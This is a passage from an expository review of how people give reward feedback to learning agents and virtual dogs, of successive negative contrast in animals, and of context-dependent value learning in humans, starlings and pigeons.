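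The teacher can remove the loops by giving less praise for steps along the way. At +0.1 for each correct move, the six-step loop totals 4 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.6 and the four-step loop totals −0.2. The teacher doesn't need to make this adjustment for a dog that takes praise as a message. That dog concludes from the original feedback that "up" is right on the first tile, on the second and so on, and it walks home.

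### What teachers did

In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on each of the 24 possible moves on the grid. Each move came from a different dog, so no dog had a history. The feedback slider ran from a shock (−1) to treats (+1). Thirty-six participants produced at least one positive cycle, judged by their own opinions of what dogs like. Ho and colleagues asked, for example, whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, and 35 people thought it would. The six-step loop earned +1.20 on average, slightly more than in the example.

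Only 15 people fell into the group that rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could collect rewards by walking back and forth. Neither hypothesis had predicted this. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest of the task for later.

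The type of reward made no detectable difference. When 80 more people did the task, 36 of the 40 who could give shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits produced positive cycles, as did 35 of the 40 who could only scold or praise.

Teachers might create loops at first and then remove them as the dog learns. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight game days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance so that it seemed to improve, then did the task perfectly on days six and seven. On the last day it walked the six-step loop and still earned +0.67 on average. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog was perfect for seven days before it walked the loop. This time the loop earned +0.19, which is not reliably different from zero. But people were still giving about +0.43 for each correct step on the way to the house, which is hard to explain if they were trying to remove the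 net reward for looping.

These participants also rated the dog's ability and its day-to-day improvement after each day. Their ability ratings closely followed how often the dog was set to choose the right move, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 in the two versions. Their improvement ratings were much less accurate (0.44 and 0.49). People who judge a learner against its current level therefore have a fairly good idea of that level, at least in a task this simple. Someone who tried to reward progress would give noisier feedback.

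### Teachers whose learners went in circles

The dogs in the earlier experiments ignored people's feedback. In the last set of experiments, 540 people trained learners that responded to it. Two of the six learning algorithms used feedback as evidence of which actions were correct, and the other four maximised reward. There were three versions, with 180 people in each. In one the dog sometimes made random moves, in another it made none, and in the third the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

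People taught all the learners to stay on the path. Those that treated feedback as a sign usually finished the task, whereas the reward maximisers often kept collecting praise along the path. Reward maximisers that planned ahead, and so were better at finding rewards, were harder to train than those that learned by trial and error. The reward maximisers could still learn the task. In simulations, a teacher taught all six algorithms by punishing mistakes moderately, giving a large reward for entering the house and giving nothing for the steps before it.

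Human teachers did not switch to this strategy. They rewarded the intermediate steps about as much when the learner was exploiting those rewards as when it was learning properly. With the randomly exploring dogs, they even gave slightly larger rewards to the algorithms that planned ahead. Participants believed their bonus depended on how the learner performed afterwards, so they had a reason to try something else.

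This is good evidence that people don't naturally design incentives, but weaker evidence that they can't learn to, since ten short game days may be too few to work out how a hidden algorithm uses feedback. Teachers may also have had trouble seeing the effect of their feedback. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have studied whether users can tell that their feedback improved a policy much less than how agents learn from it.

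A later experiment complicates the case for treating feedback as a lasting sign. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to train dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right end. Each dog started next to the door and had to learn to go right from every tile, so people first had to lure it away from the door and then reverse that lesson. A computed ideal teacher needed 11 steps on average, whichever reward-maximising learner it taught.

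People did best with a learner that ignored future rewards and moved its estimate 90% of the way to the latest feedback, succeeding with about half of these dogs in around 21 steps. They succeeded with less than a quarter of the dogs that gave considerable weight to future rewards, which fits the earlier results. But they did little better with the two learners that treated feedback as a sign, succeeding with 26% to 33%.

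Those two learners adjusted slowly to new feedback because one added up all the feedback it had received for an action and the other averaged it. If a teacher praises "left" three times at +1 and then wants to reverse the lesson, either learner needs four punishments at −1 before its score for "left" falls below zero. The fast learner needs only one, because its estimate falls from about 1 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. The averaging learner differs from the fast one only in step size, so comparing those two shows fairly directly that quick updating helped.

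The fast learner's update is essentially TAMER's, with a step size of 0.9. Quick updating helps a teacher undo an old lesson, but it also makes the learner more vulnerable to the kind of weak praise that misled the TurtleBot. Forgetting helps in Chuang and colleagues' task, so the results may not carry over to tasks in which the teacher wants each lesson to last.

### Why trainers give less feedback over time

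Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people trained TAMER learners under four conditions, and in all four the amount of feedback rose early and then fell sharply. Trainers may have given less feedback because the learner was improving, as the advantage account predicts, or because they were tired or bored.

Tiredness evidently isn't the only reason trainers give less feedback over time, because the amount they give also depends on what the learner does. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) studied people training learners that played the video game Tetris. One version of the learner was designed to make worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent, and its trainers gave more feedback overall. Boredom could still be part of the explanation, because a run of bad moves could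 regain a trainer's attention as well as give them something to correct.

In another experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 people that the learner was using their feedback, and told 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often. This counts against the leading hypothesis, that teachers cut back sharply once the learner seems good enough, as the main reason people stop giving feedback.

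Conversations between people give clearer evidence that teachers respond to performance. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 people in a game where one player collected coloured shapes and the other, who could see what the shapes were worth, sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Teachers began by describing which shapes were valuable and moved towards simple verdicts such as "good job" as their partners improved. Learners did badly in the sixth round, and teachers then shifted back towards descriptions. Tiredness can explain the move to simpler messages, but it can't easily explain the move back. However, the study measured the kind of feedback rather than the amount, and verdicts became more common as learners improved, whereas the advantage account predicts that praise should fade.

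In Ho and colleagues' experiments with improving dogs, participants had to respond to every step, so the decline appeared in the size of the rewards. Because the dog improved as the session went on, these experiments cannot separate the effects of improvement and fatigue. In the experiments with responsive learners, rewards for intermediate steps changed from day to day at a similar rate whether or not the learner went on to master the whole task, which hints that improvement was not the cause. But all the learners had mastered staying on the path, so teachers may have been praising that part less.

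The virtual-dog experiment was too short for fatigue to explain its results, but also too short to show how much of the decline over a long session comes from the learner's progress. A direct test would compare equally long sessions with a learner that improves and one that never does.

### Feedback as a sign of correctness

Praise may be a sign that an action was correct, which is different from both a score to maximise and an advantage. One of Ho and colleagues' learners shows how a machine could use such a sign. It considers 2,592 possible target behaviours, one for each way of choosing a move on every tile outside the house, and gives each a probability. After each piece of feedback it updates them:

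new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this feedback if that behaviour were the target

Suppose the dog has two possible moves on a tile, each equally likely to be correct. If teachers praise correct moves 90% of the time and wrong moves 10% of the time, praise for "up" raises the probability that "up" is correct from 50% to 90%. If they give faint praise to 60% of correct moves and 40% of wrong ones, later faint praise for "up" is weaker evidence but still raises the probability from 90% to 93%. Under this reading, the single button press that made the TurtleBot abandon its lesson would instead have slightly strengthened that lesson.

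*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues on theoretical grounds that learners should usually treat feedback from others as information about an action's value. In one example, a mentor praises a student, Allen, for writing short, clear sentences and later stops reading his work. A learner that only wanted praise would eventually stop writing such sentences once they no longer earned it. Allen keeps writing them because the praise taught him something about good writing.

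The positive cycles also count against the idea that people give exact advantages. Suppose a dog's chance of getting home is 40% from one tile and 60% from the next, and there is no penalty for moving. Moving forward then has an advantage of +0.2, and moving back has an advantage of −0.2. These gains and losses cancel around any loop as long as the dog's policy stays the same, and they total less than zero if moving is penalized. Yet people's feedback on the six-step loop added up to +1.20. The advantage of a correct step also falls to zero once the dog always takes it, but people were still giving +0.43 after seven perfect days.

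A fixed idea of correctness does not fit all the evidence either, because people often rewarded the virtual dog's detour if the dog had previously been walking through the green. They may have marked the detour as correct for a dog that was still learning to avoid the green, and as wrong for one that was ready to learn the shortest route. If so, teachers use the learner's past to decide which lesson comes next, which would also explain why so many people rewarded every step onto the path. None of these experiments tested this idea directly, and it is harder to build into a learner than a fixed score or a fixed sign, because the learner would have to infer the current lesson as well as the final goal.

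Learners seem to make inferences of this kind. Ho and colleagues describe earlier research in which learners took praise as a good sign when the teacher didn't know their ability, but as a bad sign when the teacher did, presumably because it implied that the teacher had expected little of them.

*Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) recommends that robots treat human feedback as categories rather than numbers, which would keep them from reading too much into the size of a reward. It also recommends that they allow for differences in how trainers use praise, punishment and silence. But Chuang and colleagues' results suggest that a robot should not give old and new feedback equal weight. If a teacher rewards a detour on Monday and punishes it on Friday, the robot has to recognise that the lesson may have changed, or it will keep taking the detour because of Monday's praise.

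## What animals do when a reward shrinks

TAMER and COACH respond to a smaller reward in the way their designers chose. Psychologists have been reducing animals' rewards in the laboratory since the 1920s, and their experiments show how living learners respond.

### Three predictions

In the basic experiment, one group of animals works for a large reward until the experimenter replaces it with a small one. A control group gets the small reward throughout. Daniel (2025), in *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, distinguishes three ways the first group might react. Suppose that rats run at 40 centimetres a second if they have always found one food pellet at the end of a runway, and at 70 if they have always found sixteen. The experimenter then cuts the sixteen pellets to one:

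| Assumption | Running speed after the cut (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Any reward strengthens the behaviour it follows | Stays near 70 |
| Animals respond to the size of the reward | Falls to 40 |
| Animals judge the reward against what they expected | Falls below 40, at least for a while |

In the last pattern, *successive negative contrast*, animals whose reward is cut respond less than animals that only ever had the small reward. COACH produces the pattern in the first row because it strengthens an action after any positive number. TAMER produces the second because its estimate moves towards the new reward but never past it. A learner that subtracts its expected reward can produce the third.

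A milder version of the first assumption, in which a small reward sustains only a weak habit, predicts a slow slide from 70 to 40. A fall in speed therefore does not show that animals judge rewards against expectation unless it goes below the control group's speed. Daniel criticises a mouse experiment by Casaril and colleagues (2021) for leaving out this comparison. Their mice drank less when the sugar in their water dropped from 12% to 2%, but they still seem to have drunk more than mice that had always had 2%.

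### The classic experiments

In 1928, Elliott trained rats to run through a maze for bran mash, a wet cereal they liked, and then gave them sunflower seeds instead. After the switch, the rats ran more slowly and made more errors than control rats that had received seeds from the start, as Dachowski and Brazier recount in *Consummatory incentive contrast*. Both groups now received the same seeds, so the value of the seeds alone cannot explain the difference.

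Tinklepaugh, who worked in the same laboratory, published a study of monkeys that year. *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates* (Papini, 2014) describes the design. A monkey watched the experimenter put banana under one of two cups. On some trials the experimenter then swapped the banana for lettuce behind a screen. Monkeys normally accepted lettuce, but when they had expected banana they often refused it and became aggressive towards the experimenter. They had seen the banana only moments earlier, so the experiment tests memory for a particular food rather than a standard built up over days.

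Crespi changed the amount of food instead of the kind. In his 1942 runway experiment, rats slowed after a cut until they ran more slowly than the controls, and the gap was widest four to six trials after the cut. A later paper, *Negative contrast effect as a function of magnitude of reward decrement*, tested whether larger cuts have larger effects. Five groups of 12 rats ran once a day for 20 days, each group for a different reward of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pellets. All the rats then ran 14 more trials for one pellet. The larger the cut, the further the rats' speed fell below that of the group that had always received one pellet.

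The most common version today uses sugar water. For ten days, hungry rats can drink a 32% sugar solution for five minutes a day. On the eleventh day they get a 4% solution, and they drink much less of it than rats that have had 4% all along. Their drinking then recovers to the same level as the other rats', usually within three to five days.

### Running for a reward and consuming it

A rat runs before it reaches the reward, so its speed cannot reflect a cut until the second trial with the smaller reward. Drinking can drop in the first session, because the rat tastes the weaker solution as it drinks.

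These two measures can give different results even in the same animals. In 1976, Flaherty and Caprio had rats run down a runway for sugar solution and then weakened the solution. The rats licked less than the controls but did not run more slowly. Papini cites ten papers in which rats working for sugar adjusted to a smaller reward without performing worse than the controls, and calls this one of the most puzzling results in the field. One study of lever pressing seemed to be an exception, but its lever was so close to the drink that rats could press and lick at once, so when they backed away from the disappointing drink, they also left the lever.

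This may be because the two responses require different kinds of memory. A rat can reject a drink just by noticing that it doesn't taste as usual, but to run more slowly it has to recall, at the start of the runway, what it used to find at the end. Papini suggests that rats may be bad at anticipating exactly how sweet a solution will be, though this was untested when he wrote. Brain damage can also remove one effect without the other. Rats with a damaged hippocampus, a region important for memory, no longer show the undershoot in running but still show it in drinking. Damage to the part of the thalamus that handles taste has the opposite result.

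So a reward can disappoint an animal without weakening the behaviour that earned it. Running is the more relevant measure for unlearning, and in rats the undershoot in running appears with solid food but usually not with sugar.

### Which animals show it

| Animal | Cut in reward | Responding below controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 16 pellets to 1; 32% to 4% sugar | Yes, but usually not when working for sugar |
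| Two species of opossum | 32% to 4% sugar | Yes |
| Starlings | Mealworms to turkey crumbs | Yes, in eating |
| Pigeons | 15 pellets to 1 | No |
| Toads | 1,280 to 80 seconds in water | No |
| Dogs | Liver or sausage to dry food | Disputed |
| Mice | 32% to 4% sugar | Disputed |

Researchers have also reported the undershoot in sheep and human babies, but not in goldfish or turtles. For some species, it is uncertain whether the undershoot occurs at all. *A reappraisal of successive negative contrast in two populations of domestic dogs* (Riemer, Ellis and colleagues, 2016) lists fallow deer among the animals that show the undershoot, while Papini cites the same deer study as a null result.

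The pigeons and starlings responded differently partly because experimenters tested them differently. The pigeons had to peck a key ten times for food, once a day. They learned faster for 15 pellets than for one, so they could tell the amounts apart, but after the cut they only adjusted to the new amount. The starlings ate from cups. After the cut, they ate less than the controls and moved between cups more often, but they went to the cup that used to hold mealworms about as much as the controls did. Like the rats running for sugar, they showed contrast only once they had reached the food.

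Honey bees and bumblebees also show contrast, according to Riemer and colleagues. Papini suggests that mammals' undershoot may depend on the layered cortex that only mammals have. If so, bees must produce a similar result through a different mechanism.

The positive evidence in dogs comes from Bentosela and colleagues (2009), who gave dogs food for looking an experimenter in the eyes. Dogs switched from dried liver to ordinary pellets refused food more often than dogs that had only had pellets. But only 13 dogs took part, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they looked. Riemer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 pets and 21 rescue dogs, using sausage instead of liver. After the sausage stopped, the dogs that had been getting it looked for 13.1 seconds in each two-minute trial, compared with 12.5 for the controls. When the sausage came back, they looked for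 20.8 seconds and the controls for 11.1, so they clearly cared which food they got.

Dogs also seem to tolerate getting worse food than a companion. In experiments that McGetrick and Range (2018) review in *Inequity aversion in dogs*, dogs kept offering a paw for bread while the dog beside them got sausage. But they gave up sooner when they got nothing while the other dog was fed.

Daniel's own experiment is the largest direct test of the standard procedure among the mouse studies he reviews. He gave 64 mice access to sugar solution for five minutes a day, in six groups that covered several sizes of cut in sugar concentration. The groups differed in only two of the ten sessions after the cut, and in those two sessions the mice that had lost the stronger solution drank more than the controls. But the mice had drunk similar amounts of all the solutions before the cut, which suggests that the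 strong ones were not much more rewarding than the weak ones. Mice of many strains drink the most when the solution is about 10% sugar. Daniel also picked the mice up by their tails, which can make mice less responsive to sugar.

*Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions* (Clarkson, Leach and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that mice show contrast. Mice that went from 32% to 4% sugar licked in shorter bursts than mice that had always had 4%. Daniel objects that the researchers averaged each mouse's results over several sessions. Averaging is a normal way to reduce noise and doesn't make one mouse count as several, so this objection is weaker than his complaint that other studies lack control comparisons. Mice probably can show contrast, but not reliably enough for the short daily test that works with rats.

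### Toads and the habit account

The toad *Rhinella arenarum* absorbs water through the skin of its belly, so a thirsty toad will walk down a runway to sit in a dish of water. In *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* (2011), Muzio, Pistone Creydt and colleagues trained 28 toads to do this, with one trial a day. After 12 days, the researchers switched some toads from pure water to a salt solution from which they could absorb almost no water. These toads gradually slowed towards the pace of toads that had always had the salt solution, but did not become slower than them.

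The control toads had little reason to hurry, so an undershoot may not have been possible. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which they switched toads to weaker salt solutions that were still slightly rewarding, and again the toads adjusted gradually. Papini notes that their behaviour at the dish fell a little below that of the controls, but the difference was not significant.

Muzio and colleagues think that toads learn habits. In their view, a reward strengthens a toad's tendency to walk down the runway, and a larger or more frequent reward strengthens it more. The toad does not expect any particular reward, so it cannot be disappointed. Rats, in contrast, seem to learn what reward to expect.

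The two accounts make different predictions about *extinction*, in which the experimenter stops giving rewards and waits for the behaviour to fade. If rewards build habits, animals with a history of large, regular rewards should keep going longest. But rats running for food give up sooner after large rewards than after small ones, and sooner if every run earned food than if only half did. The second result, the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*, also occurs in people. Toads that run for water once a day persist longer if every run was rewarded, as the habit account predicts.

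Rats and toads can apparently each behave like the other, depending on the task. When toads' trials are 15 seconds apart instead of 300, partial reward makes them more persistent, as it does rats. This may be because the after-effects of one trial last until the next, so a toad learns to keep going after a run that earned nothing. Pigeons also persist longer after partial reward in some experiments, although they don't show the undershoot. Rats that drink sugar instead of running for food give up sooner after partial reward and after small rewards, as toads do.

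### Frustration, search or a changed expectation

According to Abram Amsel's *frustration theory*, an unexpectedly small reward causes an unpleasant emotion, which the animal learns to associate with the place where it happened. On the animal's next visit, the runway or drinking tube makes it anticipate both food and frustration, and the conflict between the two slows it down.

The immediate emotion can also make an animal more vigorous. In experiments with two runways in a row, rats ran faster down the second after finding the first unexpectedly empty. This is partly because eating slows rats down, but there also seems to be a real burst of energy. When researchers reduced a mobile from ten pieces to two, babies about three months old who could move it by kicking cried and kicked harder. In *Bar press durations as a reliable and robust measure* (2023), Mármol Contreras, Vasquez and colleagues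 trained rats to press a bar 12 times for four pellets. When they cut the reward to one pellet, the rats held the bar down longer at each press, although they still had to press it only 12 times. Frustration theory can therefore explain both stronger and weaker responses, which makes it hard to refute unless researchers specify in advance when each should occur.

*Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) reviews the biological evidence that animals react emotionally when a reward shrinks. A cut in reward raises rats' stress hormones, and rats that can drink alcohol after a session with a reduced reward drink more of it. Anti-anxiety drugs reduce the drop in drinking when a sugar solution is weakened, but not at first. In one experiment with a longer session, chlordiazepoxide had no effect during the first five minutes with the weaker solution but reduced the drop in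 the next five. Something other than anxiety may therefore cause the initial drop.

The *functional-search hypothesis* is a less emotional explanation, in which the animal stops eating to look for the missing food. It predicts more exploring, as frustration theory does, but no reluctance to return to the place where the reward shrank. As predicted, both rats in a four-armed maze and the starlings ate less and explored more but did not avoid the place.

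In *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* (2018) by Riemer, Thompson and Burman, 18 dogs took food from four boards on the floor. After the food quality dropped, they moved between boards more often than when they had only had the poorer food, but they ate just as much and were no slower to start. The dogs had only two short trials after the drop, though, so frustration may not have had time to develop.

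In a different test, rats had two levers, one associated with twelve pellets and the other with two. They preferred the twelve-pellet lever until the experimenters cut its reward to two pellets. Then they switched to the other lever, although both now led to the same reward. This looks like avoidance, which favours frustration as the explanation, but Green and colleagues caution that the rats may instead have come to value the unchanged lever more.

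Perhaps the simplest explanation is that the animal changes its expectation, but this alone can't explain an undershoot. Correcting a prediction from sixteen pellets to one would only bring the animal to the level of the controls, which also expect one. The gap between prediction and reward must itself affect behaviour. In *Animal affect, welfare and the Bayesian brain* (2024), Lecorps and Weary describe animals as constantly predicting what will happen and correcting their predictions, with larger corrections when they were less sure to begin with. They propose that the gap affects behaviour through emotion, so their account supports frustration theory more than it competes with it.

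The best evidence for separating uncertainty from emotion comes from rats given sugar irregularly. If 32% sugar alternates unpredictably with plain water before the cut, the drop afterwards is smaller. This could be because the rats' expectations were less definite. But when experimenters gave rats chlordiazepoxide before each water session, the protection disappeared, even though their supply was just as irregular. The rats seem to have needed to feel the earlier disappointments to get used to them. Amsel similarly argued that rats persist after partial reward because they had often felt frustrated just before finding food, so frustration became a signal to keep going.

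No single explanation covers all these results. Charles Flaherty, who wrote the standard book on contrast, proposed that an animal first notices the change, then searches for the old reward, and becomes stressed only when it fails to find it. This fits the delayed effect of the drugs and would also explain why the dogs showed only searching.

### Does the animal unlearn the behaviour?

When a reward is cut to a 4% solution, rats first reject it but drink it normally again within days. In *Long-term changes in cognitive bias and coping response*, a small rat study, licking even returned towards its pre-cut rate. If the small reward had erased what the rats had learned, more of it should not have restored the behaviour. The drop is therefore mostly a temporary reaction that ends as the rat comes to expect the smaller reward.

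Still, the rat does learn something from the cut. Drugs that strengthen memory slow the recovery if rats receive them just after the first session with the weaker solution, presumably because the rats remember the disappointment better. Drugs that interfere with memory can also slow the recovery if they stop the rats from storing the drink's new, lower value. Getting used to one loss also seems to help rats with another. Rats that have recovered fully from a cut in sugar no longer slow down when the food in a runway shrinks, whereas rats with only one session of the weaker sugar still do.

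Running also recovers, and how quickly may depend on the animal's circumstances. Burman and colleagues found that rats from bare cages took longer to recover in a runway than rats from more interesting cages. Mitchell and colleagues later found a weaker contrast effect in rats from bare cages, and suggested that daily trips to the test chamber had improved their mood.

A temporary drop can have lasting consequences if the animal has an alternative. A rat in a sugar experiment has only one drinking tube, and it will come back because it is hungry. But a rat with two levers can leave the one that disappointed it and keep collecting the same reward from the other. If it never returns, it cannot learn that the first lever is just as good. Most of the recovery data come from drinking experiments, which cannot show how often this happens.

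### Why positive contrast is harder to find

In *successive positive contrast*, animals that move from a small reward to a large one respond more strongly than animals that have always had the large one. This effect is much harder to find than successive negative contrast, and the toads that went from salt solution to pure water showed no sign of it. If animals judged rewards only by the difference from what they expected, the two effects should be equally common.

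One likely reason is that the control animals are already close to their limit. A rat running for sixteen pellets may be unable to run much faster, whereas a rat running for one can easily slow down. Bitter drinks avoid this problem because animals drink much less of them than they could, and infant rats have shown positive contrast with bitter solutions. There may also be a real asymmetry, because frustration gives an animal a reason to leave a place that no longer offers enough food, but an animal that finds more food than expected only has to stay and eat it.

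### What this means for artificial learners

Animal training is good evidence that simple rewards can teach complicated behaviour without the trainer explaining the task. Rats in Mármol Contreras and colleagues' study learned to press a bar up to 20 times for one delivery of food while lights marked their progress, and dogs in Riemer and colleagues' gaze experiment learned to look a stranger in the eyes for a full second.

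But rats, unlike COACH, do not follow the rule that any reward strengthens the behaviour before it. A rat switched from a larger reward to a single pellet can run more slowly than a rat that has only ever received one pellet. Toads come closer to the rule, though they too slow down when the reward shrinks. A designer who wants to copy how animals learn would have to specify both the species and the behaviour, such as running or drinking.

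Rats also don't behave quite like a learner that subtracts its expected reward from the reward it receives. That learner responds to the difference between the two amounts, so a cut from 32 to 4 counts twice as much as a cut from 16 to 2. Papini reports that rats respond to the ratio instead, which is the same for both cuts. Food also differs from a thumbs-up because a hungry rat needs the sugar in the 4% solution and returns to it for that reason, while a thumbs-up has only the value that an algorithm's designers assign it.

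## What is lost when values are learned only within a context

Rats that slow down after their food is reduced are comparing the reward with what they used to get. A learner can also compare an option with the others available at the time. This comparison is enough to choose the better of two options that always appear together. But a learner that remembers only which option was better than its usual alternative can choose wrongly between options from different settings.

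Psychologists look for this mistake with a *transfer test*. People first learn about options in fixed pairs, each of which is a *context*. They then choose between options from different pairs, usually without feedback, so they have to rely on what they learned.

### The worse half of a good pair

In the standard design, the options are abstract symbols that pay points. Symbol A pays 10 points three times in four and nothing otherwise, an average of 7.5. Symbol B, which is paired with A, pays 10 points one time in four, an average of 2.5. In another pair, C and D pay 1 point with the same odds as A and B, so they average 0.75 and 0.25. In the key test, people choose between B and C.

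An absolute learner remembers the averages and chooses B, which is worth more than three times as much as C. A relative learner might subtract each pair's average from its outcomes, like the learners with a baseline in earlier sections. Or it might rescale the outcomes so that the best in each pair counts as 1 and the worst as 0 (*range adaptation*).

| Symbol | Average points | Minus the pair's average | Rescaled to the pair's range |
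|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | +2.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Both relative learners wrongly prefer C to B. Between A and C, the learner that subtracts prefers A, while the one that rescales has no preference.

Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, gave this task to 561 people in 11 countries, including Argentina, China, India, Iran, Morocco and the United States. (WEIRD is psychologists' shorthand for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations that most studies draw on.) During learning, participants saw how many points each symbol gave after every choice. They picked the better symbol about 80% of the time, whether the pair gave 10 points or 1. After the transfer test, they made the same choices again as lotteries, with the odds and amounts written out.

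| Choice | Chose the higher average from experience | Chose the higher average from a description |
|---|---|---|
| A or D | 70% | about 90% |
| A or C | 56% | about 90% |
| B or C | 33% | about 60% |

Two-thirds of the choices between B and C therefore went to C, the symbol worth less. B paid out less often than C, but a dislike of risk can't explain the result, because the same people mostly chose B when they could read the odds. A was worth ten times as much as C, yet people chose it over C only slightly more than half the time. This suggests that they were rescaling, since a learner that only subtracted the average would have clearly preferred A.

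People in every country preferred C to B, with no reliable differences between countries, but their choices between lotteries did vary by country. Anlló and colleagues conclude that this way of valuing rewards is "hardcoded" in human cognition. Their participants were 24 years old on average and had all completed basic schooling, so the study is better evidence that the effect is widespread among young adults than that it is innate.

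Another, simpler explanation for these results is that people count how often each symbol won and ignore how much it won. In this design, that is equivalent to rescaling, so they would also prefer C to B and have no preference between A and C, without comparing any symbol with its partner.

### When every win is worth the same

*Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017) avoids this problem because every win earned the same amount and only the chance of winning varied. Participants again saw the outcomes of both options. In one part of the task, two symbols each won 80% of the time, but one was paired with a symbol that won 20% of the time and the other with a symbol that won 60%. When people chose between the two 80% symbols, they preferred the one that had been paired with the 20% symbol. This happened both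 in a group of 30 and in a group of 24 who did the task in a brain scanner.

Klein and colleagues tested the two codes against each other with 21 new participants. One symbol won 60% of the time and its partner 10%, while another won 80% of the time and its partner 70%. The learner in their model stores only the difference within each pair, which is +50 percentage points for the 60% symbol and +10 for the 80% symbol. As the model predicts, people preferred the 60% symbol when they first had to choose between the two. The researchers compare this to someone who orders a mediocre wine over a fine one after drinking the mediocre wine alongside terrible ones and the fine wine alongside other fine ones.

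In the first two groups, how often people had chosen a symbol during learning did not predict their preference between the two 80% symbols. This counts against another possible explanation, that people were repeating a habit formed during learning, when they usually chose the better symbol in each pair.

These participants continued to see outcomes after the new pairs appeared. In the tests where one symbol was better, they learned to choose it within several trials, although their new preference was somewhat unstable. So the mistake need not last if the learner keeps getting feedback on the new pairs. It is more serious when the learner has to choose without feedback, or when a single choice matters a lot.

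Activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, matched an error in the predicted difference between the two outcomes. The researchers found no activity suited to learning each symbol's absolute value in the brain scans. They acknowledge that their scanner could have missed a brief signal. Other evidence shows that people keep some absolute information.

### Starlings and pigeons

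Starlings make a similar mistake even if they never choose between the options during training. Pompilio and Kacelnik (2010), in *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice*, argue that the birds choose by how good an option was for them when they learned about it, although they remember its physical properties accurately. In the experiment, as described by Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, birds pecked at coloured keys and received food after a fixed delay. The delays were 5 and 10 seconds for the two keys in one context, and 10 and 20 seconds for the two keys in another. The keys came one at a time, so the birds could not develop a habit of picking one over the other.

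| Choice in the test | What the starlings did |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds (worse in its context) or 10 seconds (better in its context) | Preferred the one that had been better |
| 5 seconds or 10 seconds (each better in its context) | Preferred 5 seconds |
| 10 seconds (worse in its context) or 14 seconds (better in its context) | No preference |

For the last test, the researchers trained birds with delays of 14 and 28 seconds in the second context. Starlings can tell 10 seconds from 14, and they preferred the shorter delay when both keys belonged to the same context. In the test, the 14-second option's 40% longer wait roughly cancelled the advantage of having been the better option in its own context.

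The birds remembered the delays accurately. While they waited, they pecked fastest at about the moment the food was due, which was 10 seconds for both 10-second keys. They still preferred one of these keys, so context had changed how much they valued it without changing when they expected food. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) later replicated the experiment in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*.

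A bird's condition during learning has a similar effect. Starlings learned about one key while hungry and another after being fed. In later tests they preferred the key they had learned about while hungry, whether or not they were hungry during the test. Kacelnik and colleagues conclude that an animal assigns a value to each option as it learns about it, rather than working out a preference when it has to choose between them. They also note that animals respond at least as quickly to two options as to one, which would be odd if they had to compare the two first.

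The evidence from pigeons is less clear. *Value transfer in concurrent-schedule discriminations by pigeons* (Zentall, Weaver and Sherburne, 1996) describes the experiment by Belke (1992) that inspired the starling studies. Belke trained pigeons on two pairs of keys. Each key gave food for the first peck after an unpredictable wait, which averaged 20 and 40 seconds in one pair and 40 and 80 seconds in the other. When offered the two 40-second keys together, the pigeons consistently chose the one that had been paired with the 80-second key. But they had also learned to peck that key more than its partner and the other 40-second key less than its partner, so they may just have been continuing these habits.

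Zentall and colleagues removed this difference by testing two keys that had each been the worse one in their pair. Eight pigeons learned about one 80-second key alongside a 20-second key, and another 80-second key alongside a 40-second key. They preferred the 80-second key that had been paired with the better, 20-second key, the opposite of what a relative learner would do. The researchers suggest that some of the 20-second key's value had transferred to the key it was paired with. In *Changeover behavior and preference in concurrent schedules*, Williams and Bell (1996) added a signal that showed when food was available on the 20-second key. The pigeons then pecked that key less but got food from it as often as before. In the test, they now favoured the 40-second key that had been the worse one in its pair. Belke's result therefore probably depended on how the pigeons had learned to move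 between the keys. The starling experiments are much better evidence because the birds met one key at a time.

### Why relative coding helps

Relative coding makes it easier to learn to avoid losses. Suppose one symbol loses 50 cents a quarter of the time and the other loses 50 cents three-quarters of the time. Once a person learns to choose the safer symbol, the outcome is usually zero, so no reward strengthens the choice. Standard models with absolute values therefore predict that people will learn better from gains than from losses, but people often learn equally well from both.

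*Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) explains this with a learner that subtracts the pair's average value from each outcome. In the losing pair the average is −25 cents, so an outcome of 0 cents counts as 0 − (−25) = +25. In a matching pair with gains, the average is +25 cents, so a win of 50 cents also counts as +25. The learner therefore reinforces a win and an avoided loss equally. This model fitted participants' choices better than one that used absolute values.

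The same subtraction causes mistakes in a transfer test. Relative to its pair, a symbol that loses 50 cents a quarter of the time is worth +12.5 cents, although it averages −12.5, and a symbol that wins 50 cents a quarter of the time is worth −12.5 cents, although it averages +12.5. In the final test, participants chose the losing symbol more often than the winning one when they had seen the outcomes of both symbols in each pair during learning, but not when they had seen only the outcome of their own choice.

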